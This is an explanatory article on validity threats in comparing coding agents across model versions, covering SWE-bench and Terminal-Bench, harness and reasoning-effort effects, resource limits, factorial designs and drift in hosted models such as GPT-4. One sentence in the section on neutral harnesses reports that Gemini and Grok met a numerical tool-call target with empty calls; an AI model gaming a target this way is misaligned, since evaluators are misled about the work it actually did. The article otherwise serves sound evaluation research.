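# Validity threats when coding agents are evaluated across model versions

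## What a coding-agent benchmark measures, and four ways a comparison can be wrong

A coding agent combines a language model with software that lets the model read, edit and run the code in a repository (the files and change history of a software project) over many steps. This software is called the harness, or scaffold. It gives the model instructions and tools, runs its commands and determines when an attempt ends. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source SWE-agent. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

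Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading, to compare coding agents. A company that releases a new model usually publishes its score beside the old model's, and readers take the difference as how much the model improved. This is sometimes right, but the harness, the machines or the tasks may also have changed, and a small difference may be luck.

### One task, from issue text to verdict

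*SWE-bench* (2023) set the pattern for benchmarks built from real repositories. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept only accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and dropped any pull request that didn't turn at least one failing test into a passing one, which left 2,294 tasks.

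One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a sound task. The issue text, a few lines long, reports that calling `kernS` on the string `(2*x)/(x-1)` crashes because the code reads the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The agent receives this text and the whole repository as it stood before the fix. Much of the work is finding the code to change. The average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, while the average human fix edits 33 lines.

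The harness first sends the model a system prompt (its standing instructions), the issue text and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request, such as a search for `kernS`. The harness runs the search inside a container, an isolated environment with the project's dependencies installed, and adds the output to the model's input for the next step. In the SymPy task, the model might then open the file, reproduce the crash, find the code path on which `kern` never receives a value, edit the code and try the failing line again. The attempt ends when the model stops or reaches a limit. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a later and harder benchmark, sets the limit at 50 turns.

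The evaluator's software then takes the agent's edits as a patch, a list of lines added and removed, applies it to the original code and runs tests that the agent never saw. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it; in the SymPy task, one of them checks that `kernS` returns the correct expression for the string in the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the repair, and they catch damage to the rest of the project. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, so an agent that fixes the crash but breaks one unrelated function scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

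The tests check behaviour, so the agent's patch need not resemble the reference solution, the human-written change that originally fixed the issue. Any patch that makes `kernS` return the right expression will pass. Other tasks are less fair, and audits have found many whose tests require details that the issue text never mentions.

In a benchmark run, the agent attempts every task once, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so evaluators often average the resolve rate over several runs. This average estimates pass@1, the chance that the agent solves a task on its first attempt. The resolve rate does not measure how many steps the agent took, how much it cost, or whether a maintainer would want the code.

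### Three benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI and the benchmark's creators selected in August 2024, after 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests. The developers judged that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Scores passed 80%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting them, saying that tests were faulty and that models had seen solutions in training.

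SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are in reserve and 276 come from startups' private code. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Each task adds a list of requirements to the issue text and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions and classes to write. OpenAI recommended it as the successor to Verified, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

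Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a goal, such as building a program from source, training a model or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Version 3.0 has 74 harder tasks from a wider range of work, and version 4.0 has since come out.

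### What can differ between two evaluations

A score belongs to a configuration, the full combination of model, harness, prompt, settings and machines. Two scores published under the same benchmark name can differ in any of these respects:

- The weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. This is the change most readers have in mind when they compare versions.
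- The serving software and hardware that run the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tried openly available models through several hosting companies. Some hosts cut answers short, and one never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels.
- The harness. Epoch AI reports that changing it alone makes a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 15% for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list leaderboard results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, that run from 58.0% to 79.8% on Terminal-Bench depending on the harness.
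- The system prompt. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and found four different prompts. Varying the prompt and sampling settings gave average scores between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain on 198 questions. Epoch AI expects prompts to matter more for agents.
- Reasoning effort, the amount of computation the model spends on an answer. Gorinova and colleagues note that it can alter the quality of the output while the model's name and the agent's code stay the same.
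- The tools, including access to the web. Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaves the internet open and instructs agents not to look for solutions there.
- The machines on which the agent works, with their memory, processors and time limits. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers gave every task a limit of eight hours, and frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.
- The benchmark itself. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes a revision that repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Evaluators also leave out tasks that their own machines cannot run reliably: OpenAI used 477 of the 500 Verified tasks to test its o3 and o4-mini models, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on 484.

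Some of these changes are announced. Developers give new models new version numbers. Epoch AI states on its results page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, which warns readers against comparing scores across that date. Terminal-Bench uses a numbering rule adopted from software releases. If the first number changes, evaluators must rerun the agents because the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed. If the second changes, they can regrade stored results, and if only the third changes, old results remain valid. The release after 3.0 became 4.0 because the maintainers had changed the machine resources and removed eight tasks.

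A company can also rewrite the system prompt or replace the serving software behind a product without changing the product's name. The resulting change in behaviour is drift, whatever its cause. Benchmarks can change in a similar way. Among the faults that Snorkel AI lists in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are tasks that relied on outside software which changed after the benchmark was built, so the tasks changed even though nobody had edited them. Even careful reports can leave the model version unclear. Deng and colleagues describe the models they tested as the latest versions on 18 September 2025, so readers can identify the models only if they know what each name referred to on that day.

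Evaluators who know about a change can hold it constant or test its effect separately. Otherwise, they will attribute its effect to whatever they meant to compare.

### Four claims from one difference

Suppose that version A of a coding agent resolves 300 of 500 tasks (60%) and version B resolves 315 (63%), with one run each. These totals do not show which tasks each version resolved. B may have resolved every task that A did plus 15 more, or it may have resolved 60 that A failed and failed 45 that A resolved. People could draw at least four conclusions from this result, and evidence that supports one may not support another.

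The most modest claim is that B really has a higher resolve rate than A on this benchmark, whatever the cause. This claim requires statistical conclusion validity, which means that the data are sufficient to establish that a difference exists and how large it is. Agents' results vary from run to run, so A might score closer to B on a second run.

To credit the gain to the new weights, a developer needs internal validity, which means that the claimed cause did produce the observed difference. If B also came with a new harness, the harness could explain the three-point gap, which is well within the range of the harness effects above. Differences in how tasks are counted could alone produce nearly all of the gap. If 23 of the 500 tasks will not run on the evaluator's machines, one report might count them as failures and another might exclude them. The same 300 successes would then give a score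 of 60.0% (300 of 500) in the first report and 62.9% (300 of 477) in the second.

Or someone may conclude that B is better at software engineering. That conclusion requires construct validity, meaning that the score measures the ability it is said to measure. The benchmark records whether patches pass certain tests, which is only part of software engineering. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent detailed requirements, so it tests whether the agent can carry out a specified change but not whether it can work out what a vague request means. It is also hard to tell from the size of a score gap how much two models differ in ability. For example, two Anthropic models running in Claude Code, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, are 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0.

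A team choosing an agent wants to know whether B will do better on its own code. To answer that, a benchmark result needs external validity, which means that it holds for other tasks, users, settings and times. Deng and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort were almost level on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, at 42.7% and 41.8%. On the startups' private code, GPT-5 led by 15.7% to 9.1%, or roughly 43 tasks to 25. A team using only the public scores would have had little reason to prefer either model.

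Not everyone needs all four. The causal claim matters to a researcher who tracks how fast models improve, but the team choosing an agent can do without it, since it will receive B's harness and weights together and it hardly matters which of them helped. How a flaw is classified can also depend on the claim. Gorinova and colleagues treat the mixing of model and harness in one score as a failure of discriminant validity, the part of construct validity that concerns whether a measure can separate one thing from another. That fits a score labelled "model ability". If the claim is that new weights raised the score, the same mixing is a problem of internal validity.

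### The origin of the four kinds, and a dispute over two of them

The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in a 1957 paper on experiments in social settings. He and Thomas Cook added statistical conclusion validity and construct validity in *Quasi-Experimentation* (1979), a book about field studies in which researchers cannot control everything or assign people to groups at random. Evaluators of hosted coding agents often have similarly limited control, because the vendor controls the serving software and sometimes the system prompt.

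Software engineering researchers adopted the scheme unevenly. In *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering*, Siegmund, Siegmund and Apel (2015) reviewed 405 papers from three leading venues. Of the 381 that used an empirical method, 177 did not explicitly mention threats to validity, and only 88 distinguished between kinds of threat.

They also asked 79 members of programme committees and editorial boards which kind of validity a study should favour. Of these, 51% chose external validity, 20% chose internal validity, and 29% wanted a balance. Stefan Hanenberg, for example, favoured internal validity when he built a programming language for a single experiment with students. The language had two forms that differed only in their type system (the rules for what kind of data a variable may hold). Only the type system could therefore explain a difference in the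 students' performance, but professional programmers don't use that language. Another group favoured external validity and watched professionals from several companies at their everyday work. This is realistic, but anything they observed could have dozens of causes. Some respondents saw no value in controlled studies, while others would not trust a result without one.

Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey with 68 reviewers. Awareness of the trade-off had grown, but the change in preferences was not statistically significant. Many respondents still equated external validity with realism, for which Mailach and colleagues use a separate term, ecological validity. A study inside a real company can be realistic even though its findings may not hold at another company.

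Evaluators of coding agents face the same choice. They can run both versions in one plain harness, which isolates the model, or run each in its vendor's own product, which is closer to how people use it. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually enough for comparing models, but says evaluators need the leading products to find out what the best systems can do. SWE-bench has a full leaderboard for systems of any design and a "Bash Only" leaderboard intended to compare the models themselves.

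The dispute should matter less here than in studies of programmers. A person who has solved a task can't attempt it fresh again, but an agent can if the evaluator resets its container and the agent keeps no memory of the earlier attempt. The evaluator can therefore run the same 500 tasks under both arrangements, which takes machine time and model usage.

### Measurement invariance

Comparing two scores also requires that the test work the same way for both versions. If two pupils are equally good at arithmetic, but one reads English fluently and the other began learning it last year, the second will probably score lower on an arithmetic test written as English word problems. The test may rank fluent readers very well by arithmetic ability, but a difference in scores between fluent readers and learners reflects both arithmetic and reading ability.

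Researchers who study tests refer to the missing property as measurement invariance. Let *X* be the score, *θ* the underlying ability and *g* the group to which the test-taker belongs. Invariance holds if

P(*X* = *x* | *θ*, *g*) = P(*X* = *x* | *θ*)

for every score *x*, every level of ability and every group. Once the ability is known, the group adds no information about the score. In a comparison of agents the groups are the versions: if A and B were equally able, they would have the same chance of passing each task.

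A benchmark can be inaccurate and still meet this condition. Suppose faulty tests reject one correct patch in ten, whichever version wrote it. True success rates of 66.7% and 70% would then appear as 60% and 63%. Both scores would be too low and the gap slightly smaller, but the better version would still score higher.

A fault biases a comparison when it affects one version more than the other. Anthropic describes a case from the evaluation organisation METR in which several tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions lost credit and did worse than models that ignored the stated target. On such tasks, a new version that follows instructions more exactly would appear to have got worse. If A lost 15 tasks by stopping at the stated targets, and B passed them by exceeding the targets, the grading rule would account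 for the whole difference between 300 and 315. An identical harness can also favour one version because, as Gorinova and colleagues observe, a model may have been trained with particular tools, and so fit that harness better than an equally able model would.

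## Deciding what is compared and holding the rest constant

Before running anything, an evaluator has to decide whether "the version" means the weights alone, the weights together with the harness their maker built for them, or everything a customer gets with the product. This choice can change which version wins.

### One harness, two harnesses or two products

The evaluator can run both models with the same tools, settings and limits in a neutral harness, meaning one that neither maker designed for its own models. A common choice is mini-SWE-agent, a very small harness whose only tool is the command line. If B then resolves more tasks, the model is the likely cause, at least in that harness.

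Another option is to run each model in its maker's harness, for instance Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, while keeping the harness releases, machines and limits constant. This compares two pairings of model and harness, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from the models.

A buyer may prefer to test two complete products with their default settings and the vendors' current prompts. This shows what a customer would have received on the day of the test, but does little to explain why one product did better. The result also soon becomes outdated because vendors keep updating their products.

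Published tables sometimes compare models that were run in different harnesses. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Terminal-Bench 2.0 results in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.6 came from Terminus-2, the benchmark's own baseline harness, except for those of OpenAI's models, which ran in Codex. Readers can't use such a table to compare the models alone.

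A neutral harness makes models easier to compare because both get the same tools and feedback, and if it is open source, other evaluators can install the same release later. But it is less realistic, and it may not accommodate habits that a model has learned in training. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports such habits from building one harness for seven families of models. GPT models tend to submit edits in a particular patch format. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, and better once the developers split it up. Most models benefited from line numbers in a displayed file, but Grok had trouble distinguishing the numbers from the text.

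With a few adjustments of this kind, the common harness did well. Of 66 scores that the models' makers had published, 61 fell within or below the 95% interval of the scores that Gupta and colleagues obtained. A carefully built neutral harness therefore need not lower models' scores much. But the harness differed slightly between models. Claude models worked better with a numerical target, such as 50 or more tool calls. Gemini and Grok often met that target with empty calls, so they were encouraged to use tools without being given a number. An evaluator who makes such adjustments has to take similar care with each model and publish the differences.

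A model doesn't always perform best in its maker's own harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and four other harnesses on three benchmarks. Claude Code came first on two of them, but on Terminal-Bench 4 the model scored 8 points higher in OpenHands, an open-source harness. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The study counted only one attempt per task, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Still, an evaluator can't assume that running each model in its maker's harness shows it at its best.

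If both versions come from the same maker, both can run in that maker's harness, which avoids much of this dispute. The evaluator still has to choose a release of the harness.

### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Harnesses change far more often than models. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the releases of five open-source harnesses up to February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Google's Gemini CLI 10.3, Alibaba's Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. These counts seem to include many preview and nightly builds, since fewer than 50 of Qwen Code's 288 releases were stable. Even so, two tests of "Codex" a month apart have probably used different versions of the harness.

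To find out how such updates affect an agent, Ben Sghaier and colleagues held the model constant and changed only the harness. They ran the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct on their own server, so no vendor could alter it during the study. They installed 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code, from 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, and tested each on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The sample followed the benchmark's mix of difficulty, with 20 tasks that developers had expected to take under 15 minutes, 25 up to an hour and five longer. They ran each release twice on every task, with a limit of 600 seconds per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

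The resolve rate averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. The rank correlation between release order and resolve rate was 0.208 (p = 0.231), where 1 would mean that every release had a higher resolve rate than the one before it. Token use rose clearly, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, an increase of about 70% that is rounded up to "nearly double" in the abstract. Tool calls also tended to rise, but unevenly, ranging from 6.9 to 14.3 per task.

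Two changes account for much of the extra token use. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of each task grew by about 8%, and the later releases took 18% more turns. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn, so the effects of a longer opening and more turns multiply. Some jumps were sudden. Release 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and had the same 26% resolve rate, but used 52% more tokens. Every change had passed the project's automated tests, because they checked whether the software worked, not how well the agent performed.

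Fifty tasks are too few to show which of the 35 releases were better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to harness changes because the two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. But this means that about one task in eight had different outcomes even though nothing had changed between attempts. At that rate, 35 equally good releases would show a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest scores. The actual gap was 16 points, so the harness probably had some effect, but much of the movement from one release to the next could be noise. For comparison, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores for one unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified.

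The finding of no significant improvement needs similar care. With 35 releases, a correlation of 0.208 is compatible with anything from a slight decline to a fairly strong rise. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that the study could rule out a steady gain of more than about 7 points on these tasks over the whole series, but not a gain of 3 or 4 points, which is large enough for a vendor to advertise.

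The time limit may also have hidden an improvement, because later releases took more turns and may have run out of time on tasks they would otherwise have solved. The study covers only one harness with one model. Harness developers add features with newer models in mind, and an older model may be unable to use them.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The old release came within one task of the current one, which resolved 35 or 36. With so few tasks, this result can't rule out a difference of several points, but it makes a large yearly gain from the harness alone unlikely for that model.

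### When the ranking depends on the harness

Harnesses suit some models better than others, which can distort a comparison. A harness that gave every model the same advantage would do little harm.

In the study by Li and colleagues, the ranking of two leading models reversed when the harness changed. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 resolved 36 in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra resolved 31. In PI, a much sparser open-source harness, Claude resolved 19 and GPT resolved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, but the 24-task swing in the gap between the models is much harder to explain by chance.

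The attempt records suggest how such swings arise. PI sets no time limit on a command by default, so a command that never returns can use up the rest of the attempt. This happened 34 times across two benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on more than half of its commands, which protected it. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 attempts this way, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required part of an edit command. Kimi K3 did best in a harness with separate tools for writing and editing files, where it avoided the error.

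The differences can be even larger for small models. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, combined three open-weight models with six harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next resolved 63 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in SWE-agent, while GLM-4.7-Flash resolved 42 in OpenHands and 51 in SWE-agent. Each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses were 28 to 44 points apart. However, Zhao and colleagues adjusted some limits during the study to stop very long attempts, and these limits were not equivalent across harnesses. Two of the six harnesses also ran without their usual testing stages.

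Liu and Han found much smaller effects. Their study is the most useful check on the others because they also reran unchanged agents. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could usually rule out a difference of more than 5 points between two harnesses.

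There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 percentage points lower than the other two harnesses on the 445 tasks. This is probably because, unlike Claude Code, it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

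Other studies fall between these results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points, most of them compatible with zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) moved four models from mini-SWE-agent to three fuller harnesses. None of the twelve combinations improved. Seven were statistically indistinguishable from the original, and the worst, GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex, fell by 29 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports rankings that reverse when the harness changes.

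Part of the disagreement may come from how well the evaluators connected each harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The effect of the harness also depends on the model. For capable models in mature, properly connected harnesses, it typically seems to be a few points. That is still as large as many gaps between successive versions, and the exceptions are hard to predict. Running both versions in a second harness is therefore a better safeguard than arguing about which harness is neutral. If B leads in both, the claim that it is the better model is much stronger.

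### Reasoning effort, tokens and time

Most current models have a setting for reasoning effort, with levels such as low, medium and high. A difference in this setting can look like a difference between versions. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each resolve 44% of a benchmark's tasks at low effort and 54% at high effort. An evaluator who ran the old version at low effort and the new one at high effort could then report a 10-point improvement.

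Using the same effort label for both versions doesn't guarantee a fair match. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes how developers create these settings. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its system prompt. Qwen3 enforces a limit by cutting the reasoning short, and Kimi K3 was trained with a penalty for attempts that exceeded a token budget. None of these methods ensures that a higher setting will do better on a particular task. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which ran two of its twelve agents at "max" and the others at "high", warns that the setting does not equalise computation across providers. Computation could also differ between two versions from one provider if the training has changed.

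Weinberger and Hozez (2026) argue in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* that effort also interacts with the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode, a rise small enough to be noise.

The evaluator can run both versions at the same labeled level, which reproduces what happens when a user upgrades and leaves the settings alone. Matching the average tokens or cost per task is better for learning whether B makes better use of the same resources. The most informative method is to run both versions at several levels and plot resolve rate against cost. If B is higher at every cost, the choice of level no longer matters. This method requires more runs for each added level, so a team with little money may have to use one level and publish the token use beside the score.

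A token cap alone can change the score. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) set caps low enough to interrupt the agent's work, and the resolve rate ranged from 63.0% to 82.4% depending on the cap. Telling the agent its budget helped no more than adding a sentence with no useful content. If a new version works longer before it commits to an answer, a tight cap will lower its score more than the old version's.

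Time limits have the same effect, and the evidence for this is strong. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mainly made the models faster, but an evaluator who saw only the standard scores would have concluded that it made them more capable.

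Speed is worth measuring if users care about it, but a time limit also counts the time that the model's server takes to respond, which depends on hardware and load. Equal time limits can therefore be unfair. For the models that they hosted themselves, Liu and Han gave Claude Code twice the time limit of the other harnesses because each of its steps took about twice as long on their servers. Equal limits on the number of turns may also be unfair, because one harness may count several calls to the model as a single turn. Some harnesses don't allow a turn limit at all. Vats and Golev could limit two of their harnesses to 40 turns but not OpenCode, where 12% to 29% of attempts ran past 40 turns.

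Even official scores can come from runs with different limits. Gupta and colleagues note that most makers report Terminal-Bench 2 results under the benchmark's time and memory limits, while the published results for Qwen models come from runs without them. They found that removing the limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points in their own tests. Rerunning a sample of tasks on both versions with a much longer time limit is a sensible check. If the gap between the versions shrinks, speed explains part of it.

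### How the machines affect the score

An agent's container has a fixed amount of memory, disk space and processor time. If a command needs more memory than the container allows, the system kills the command. The agent may see an error and try something else, or the whole container may fail and end the attempt. A slow processor can also cause an attempt to fail, because a build that takes twice as long leaves less time for the repair.

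In February 2026, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings to measure how resource limits affect scores. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the settings with the fewest and the most resources (p < 0.01), which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard. Harness Guide's *Infrastructure Noise in Agent Evaluations*, a third-party account, reports that infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under the specified limits to 2.1% when the containers could use three times as much. The score barely changed between those two settings.

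Fewer crashes did not bring the expected rise in solved tasks, probably because many of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Most of the 6 points must then have come from the more generous settings, where agents could succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing a large software library. Extra resources therefore make a benchmark more reliable at first, but beyond some point they also make it easier.

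Running both versions on identical machines cancels out some of this, but not if B tends to choose methods that need more memory than A's, because a tight memory limit then penalises B more. Evaluators should record how much memory each version used and how many of its attempts the system killed. Terminal-Bench ran calibration experiments to set the resources for version 4.0 of its benchmark.

Some tasks are impossible to solve on the evaluator's machines. The simplest way to find them is to apply the reference solution and run the tests before any agent starts. If this human-written fix fails, the environment or the tests are at fault. Ben Sghaier and colleagues removed eight SWE-bench Verified tasks for this reason. Liu and Han removed eight tasks that needed a public web service for grading, and could score only 445 of another 447 tasks.

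Evaluators have to repeat this check over time. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 developed faults after release because outside packages, websites or services had changed. Each fault broke the reference solution, so rerunning that solution would have exposed it. Another eight tasks had problems with their environment, including memory or disk limits that were too tight. Where a limit was the cause, the repair raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. This is a minimum, since an agent that has to find the solution may need more than the reference solution does. Buchanan and colleagues also cite the developer Z.ai, whose repairs to the environments alone shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points.

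The evaluator should settle the list of excluded tasks before seeing any agent's results and use it for both versions. The same applies to the rule for handling crashes, on which researchers differ. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, whatever caused it. Liu and Han exclude attempts lost to infrastructure faults, and Li and colleagues repeat the affected tasks and use the last result. *Accelerate Bench* excludes attempts that an outside service interrupted but keeps those in which the agent ran out of memory, which is sensible because the agent's own actions caused the failure. Network access must also be the same for both versions, since an agent that can reach the project's website may find the finished fix.

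### Separating the model from the harness

Vendors often release a new model and a new harness together. To separate their effects, the evaluator can test all four combinations of old and new. In the earlier example, version A resolved 300 of 500 tasks and version B resolved 315. Suppose that A was the old model in the old harness, B was the new model in the new harness, and the two missing combinations gave these results:

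| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 300 | 303 |
| New model | 306 | 315 |

In the old harness, the new model adds 6 tasks (306 − 300). In the new harness, it adds 12 (315 − 303). The new harness adds 3 tasks with the old model (303 − 300) and 9 with the new one (315 − 306). The model's effect therefore depends on the harness, and the size of this dependence is the interaction:

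(315 − 303) − (306 − 300) = 6 tasks.

The full gain of 15 tasks consists of 6 from the model alone, 3 from the harness alone and 6 that appear only when both change. The last 6 could arise if the new harness included a tool that only the new model had learned to use well. The model's contribution therefore depends on the harness. A team that keeps its old harness will gain 6 tasks from the new model, while a team that has already updated its harness will gain 12. The average is 9 tasks, or 1.8 percentage points, and an evaluator who reports only this figure should state that it is an average over the two harnesses.

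The new model could also be worse than the old one and still produce the published scores of 300 for the old model in the old harness and 315 for the new model in the new harness. If the old model had resolved 318 tasks in the new harness and the new model 297 in the old one, the new model would be 3 tasks worse in either harness, and either model would resolve 18 more tasks in the new harness than in the old one.

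Liu and Han's results contain a real case of two successive models, although the harnesses are two different programs rather than two releases of one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and both attempted the 45 hard tasks. The scores for the newer model are averages of two runs:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.5 | 27 |

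In OpenCode, the new model appears much better than the old one, solving 8 more tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, it appears slightly worse. The interaction, which is the difference between these two changes, is 9.5 tasks, or 21 percentage points. Judging by how often outcomes changed when Liu and Han reran the same agent, chance would typically move this figure by about 3 tasks in either direction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But this pair is one of the most striking of the many in their study, and such pairs tend to look less extreme when retested. The old model was never run on the larger set of tasks, where the new one performed almost equally well in both harnesses.

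The design needs four benchmark runs, while a simple comparison needs two. With the same number of runs in each cell, the interaction's margin of error is twice that of the average model effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many runs. A team that can't do that many runs can still use the four cells to estimate the average effects and to notice a very large interaction.

A cell may be unavailable because the vendor has withdrawn the old model or because the old harness can't connect to the new one. Ben Sghaier and colleagues had to leave out the earliest releases of Qwen Code because those couldn't use a model on a local server. If only the old model in the new harness is missing, the evaluator can still measure what the new model adds in the old harness and what the new harness adds to the new model. In the first example these gains are 6 and 9 tasks, which add up to the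 full 15, but the 9 includes the interaction, and the evaluator can't separate it out.

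## Detecting unannounced changes in a served model or product

The comparisons described so far assume that a model or harness stays the same during testing. With a hosted model, the evaluator can't be sure of this.

### What a model name fixes

When a program sends a request to a hosted model, the vendor's software picks a server, fills in any settings the request left out and runs the weights on one of several kinds of chip. The model's name usually identifies only the weights. An undated name such as "GPT-4" may not identify even those, because the vendor can redirect it to a newer release.

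To prevent such redirection, vendors offer pinned snapshots, which are releases whose names, often dated, should always refer to the same weights. Even with a pinned snapshot, the serving software, chips and default settings can still change, as can the harness of a product such as Claude Code. The vendor can also withdraw the snapshot later.

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran exactly the same software, so drift could not happen (comment reproduced in Willison, 2024). The next year, faults in the serving software degraded several Claude models.

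### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In the coding task, they gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and sent each reply straight to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June.

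*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes the conclusion many readers drew that GPT-4 had become less capable. It distinguishes what a model can do from how it behaves in response to a particular prompt. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which made the reply invalid as a program. In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, and the share of accepted solutions rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The same replies show a fall of 42 points if the extra text is kept and a rise of 18 if it is removed, although with 50 problems even the rise is uncertain.

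Chen and colleagues still regard the formatting as a problem, because the prompt asked for code only and the change could break software that used the replies directly. That is a reasonable complaint about how well GPT-4 followed instructions, but it doesn't show that the model became worse at programming.

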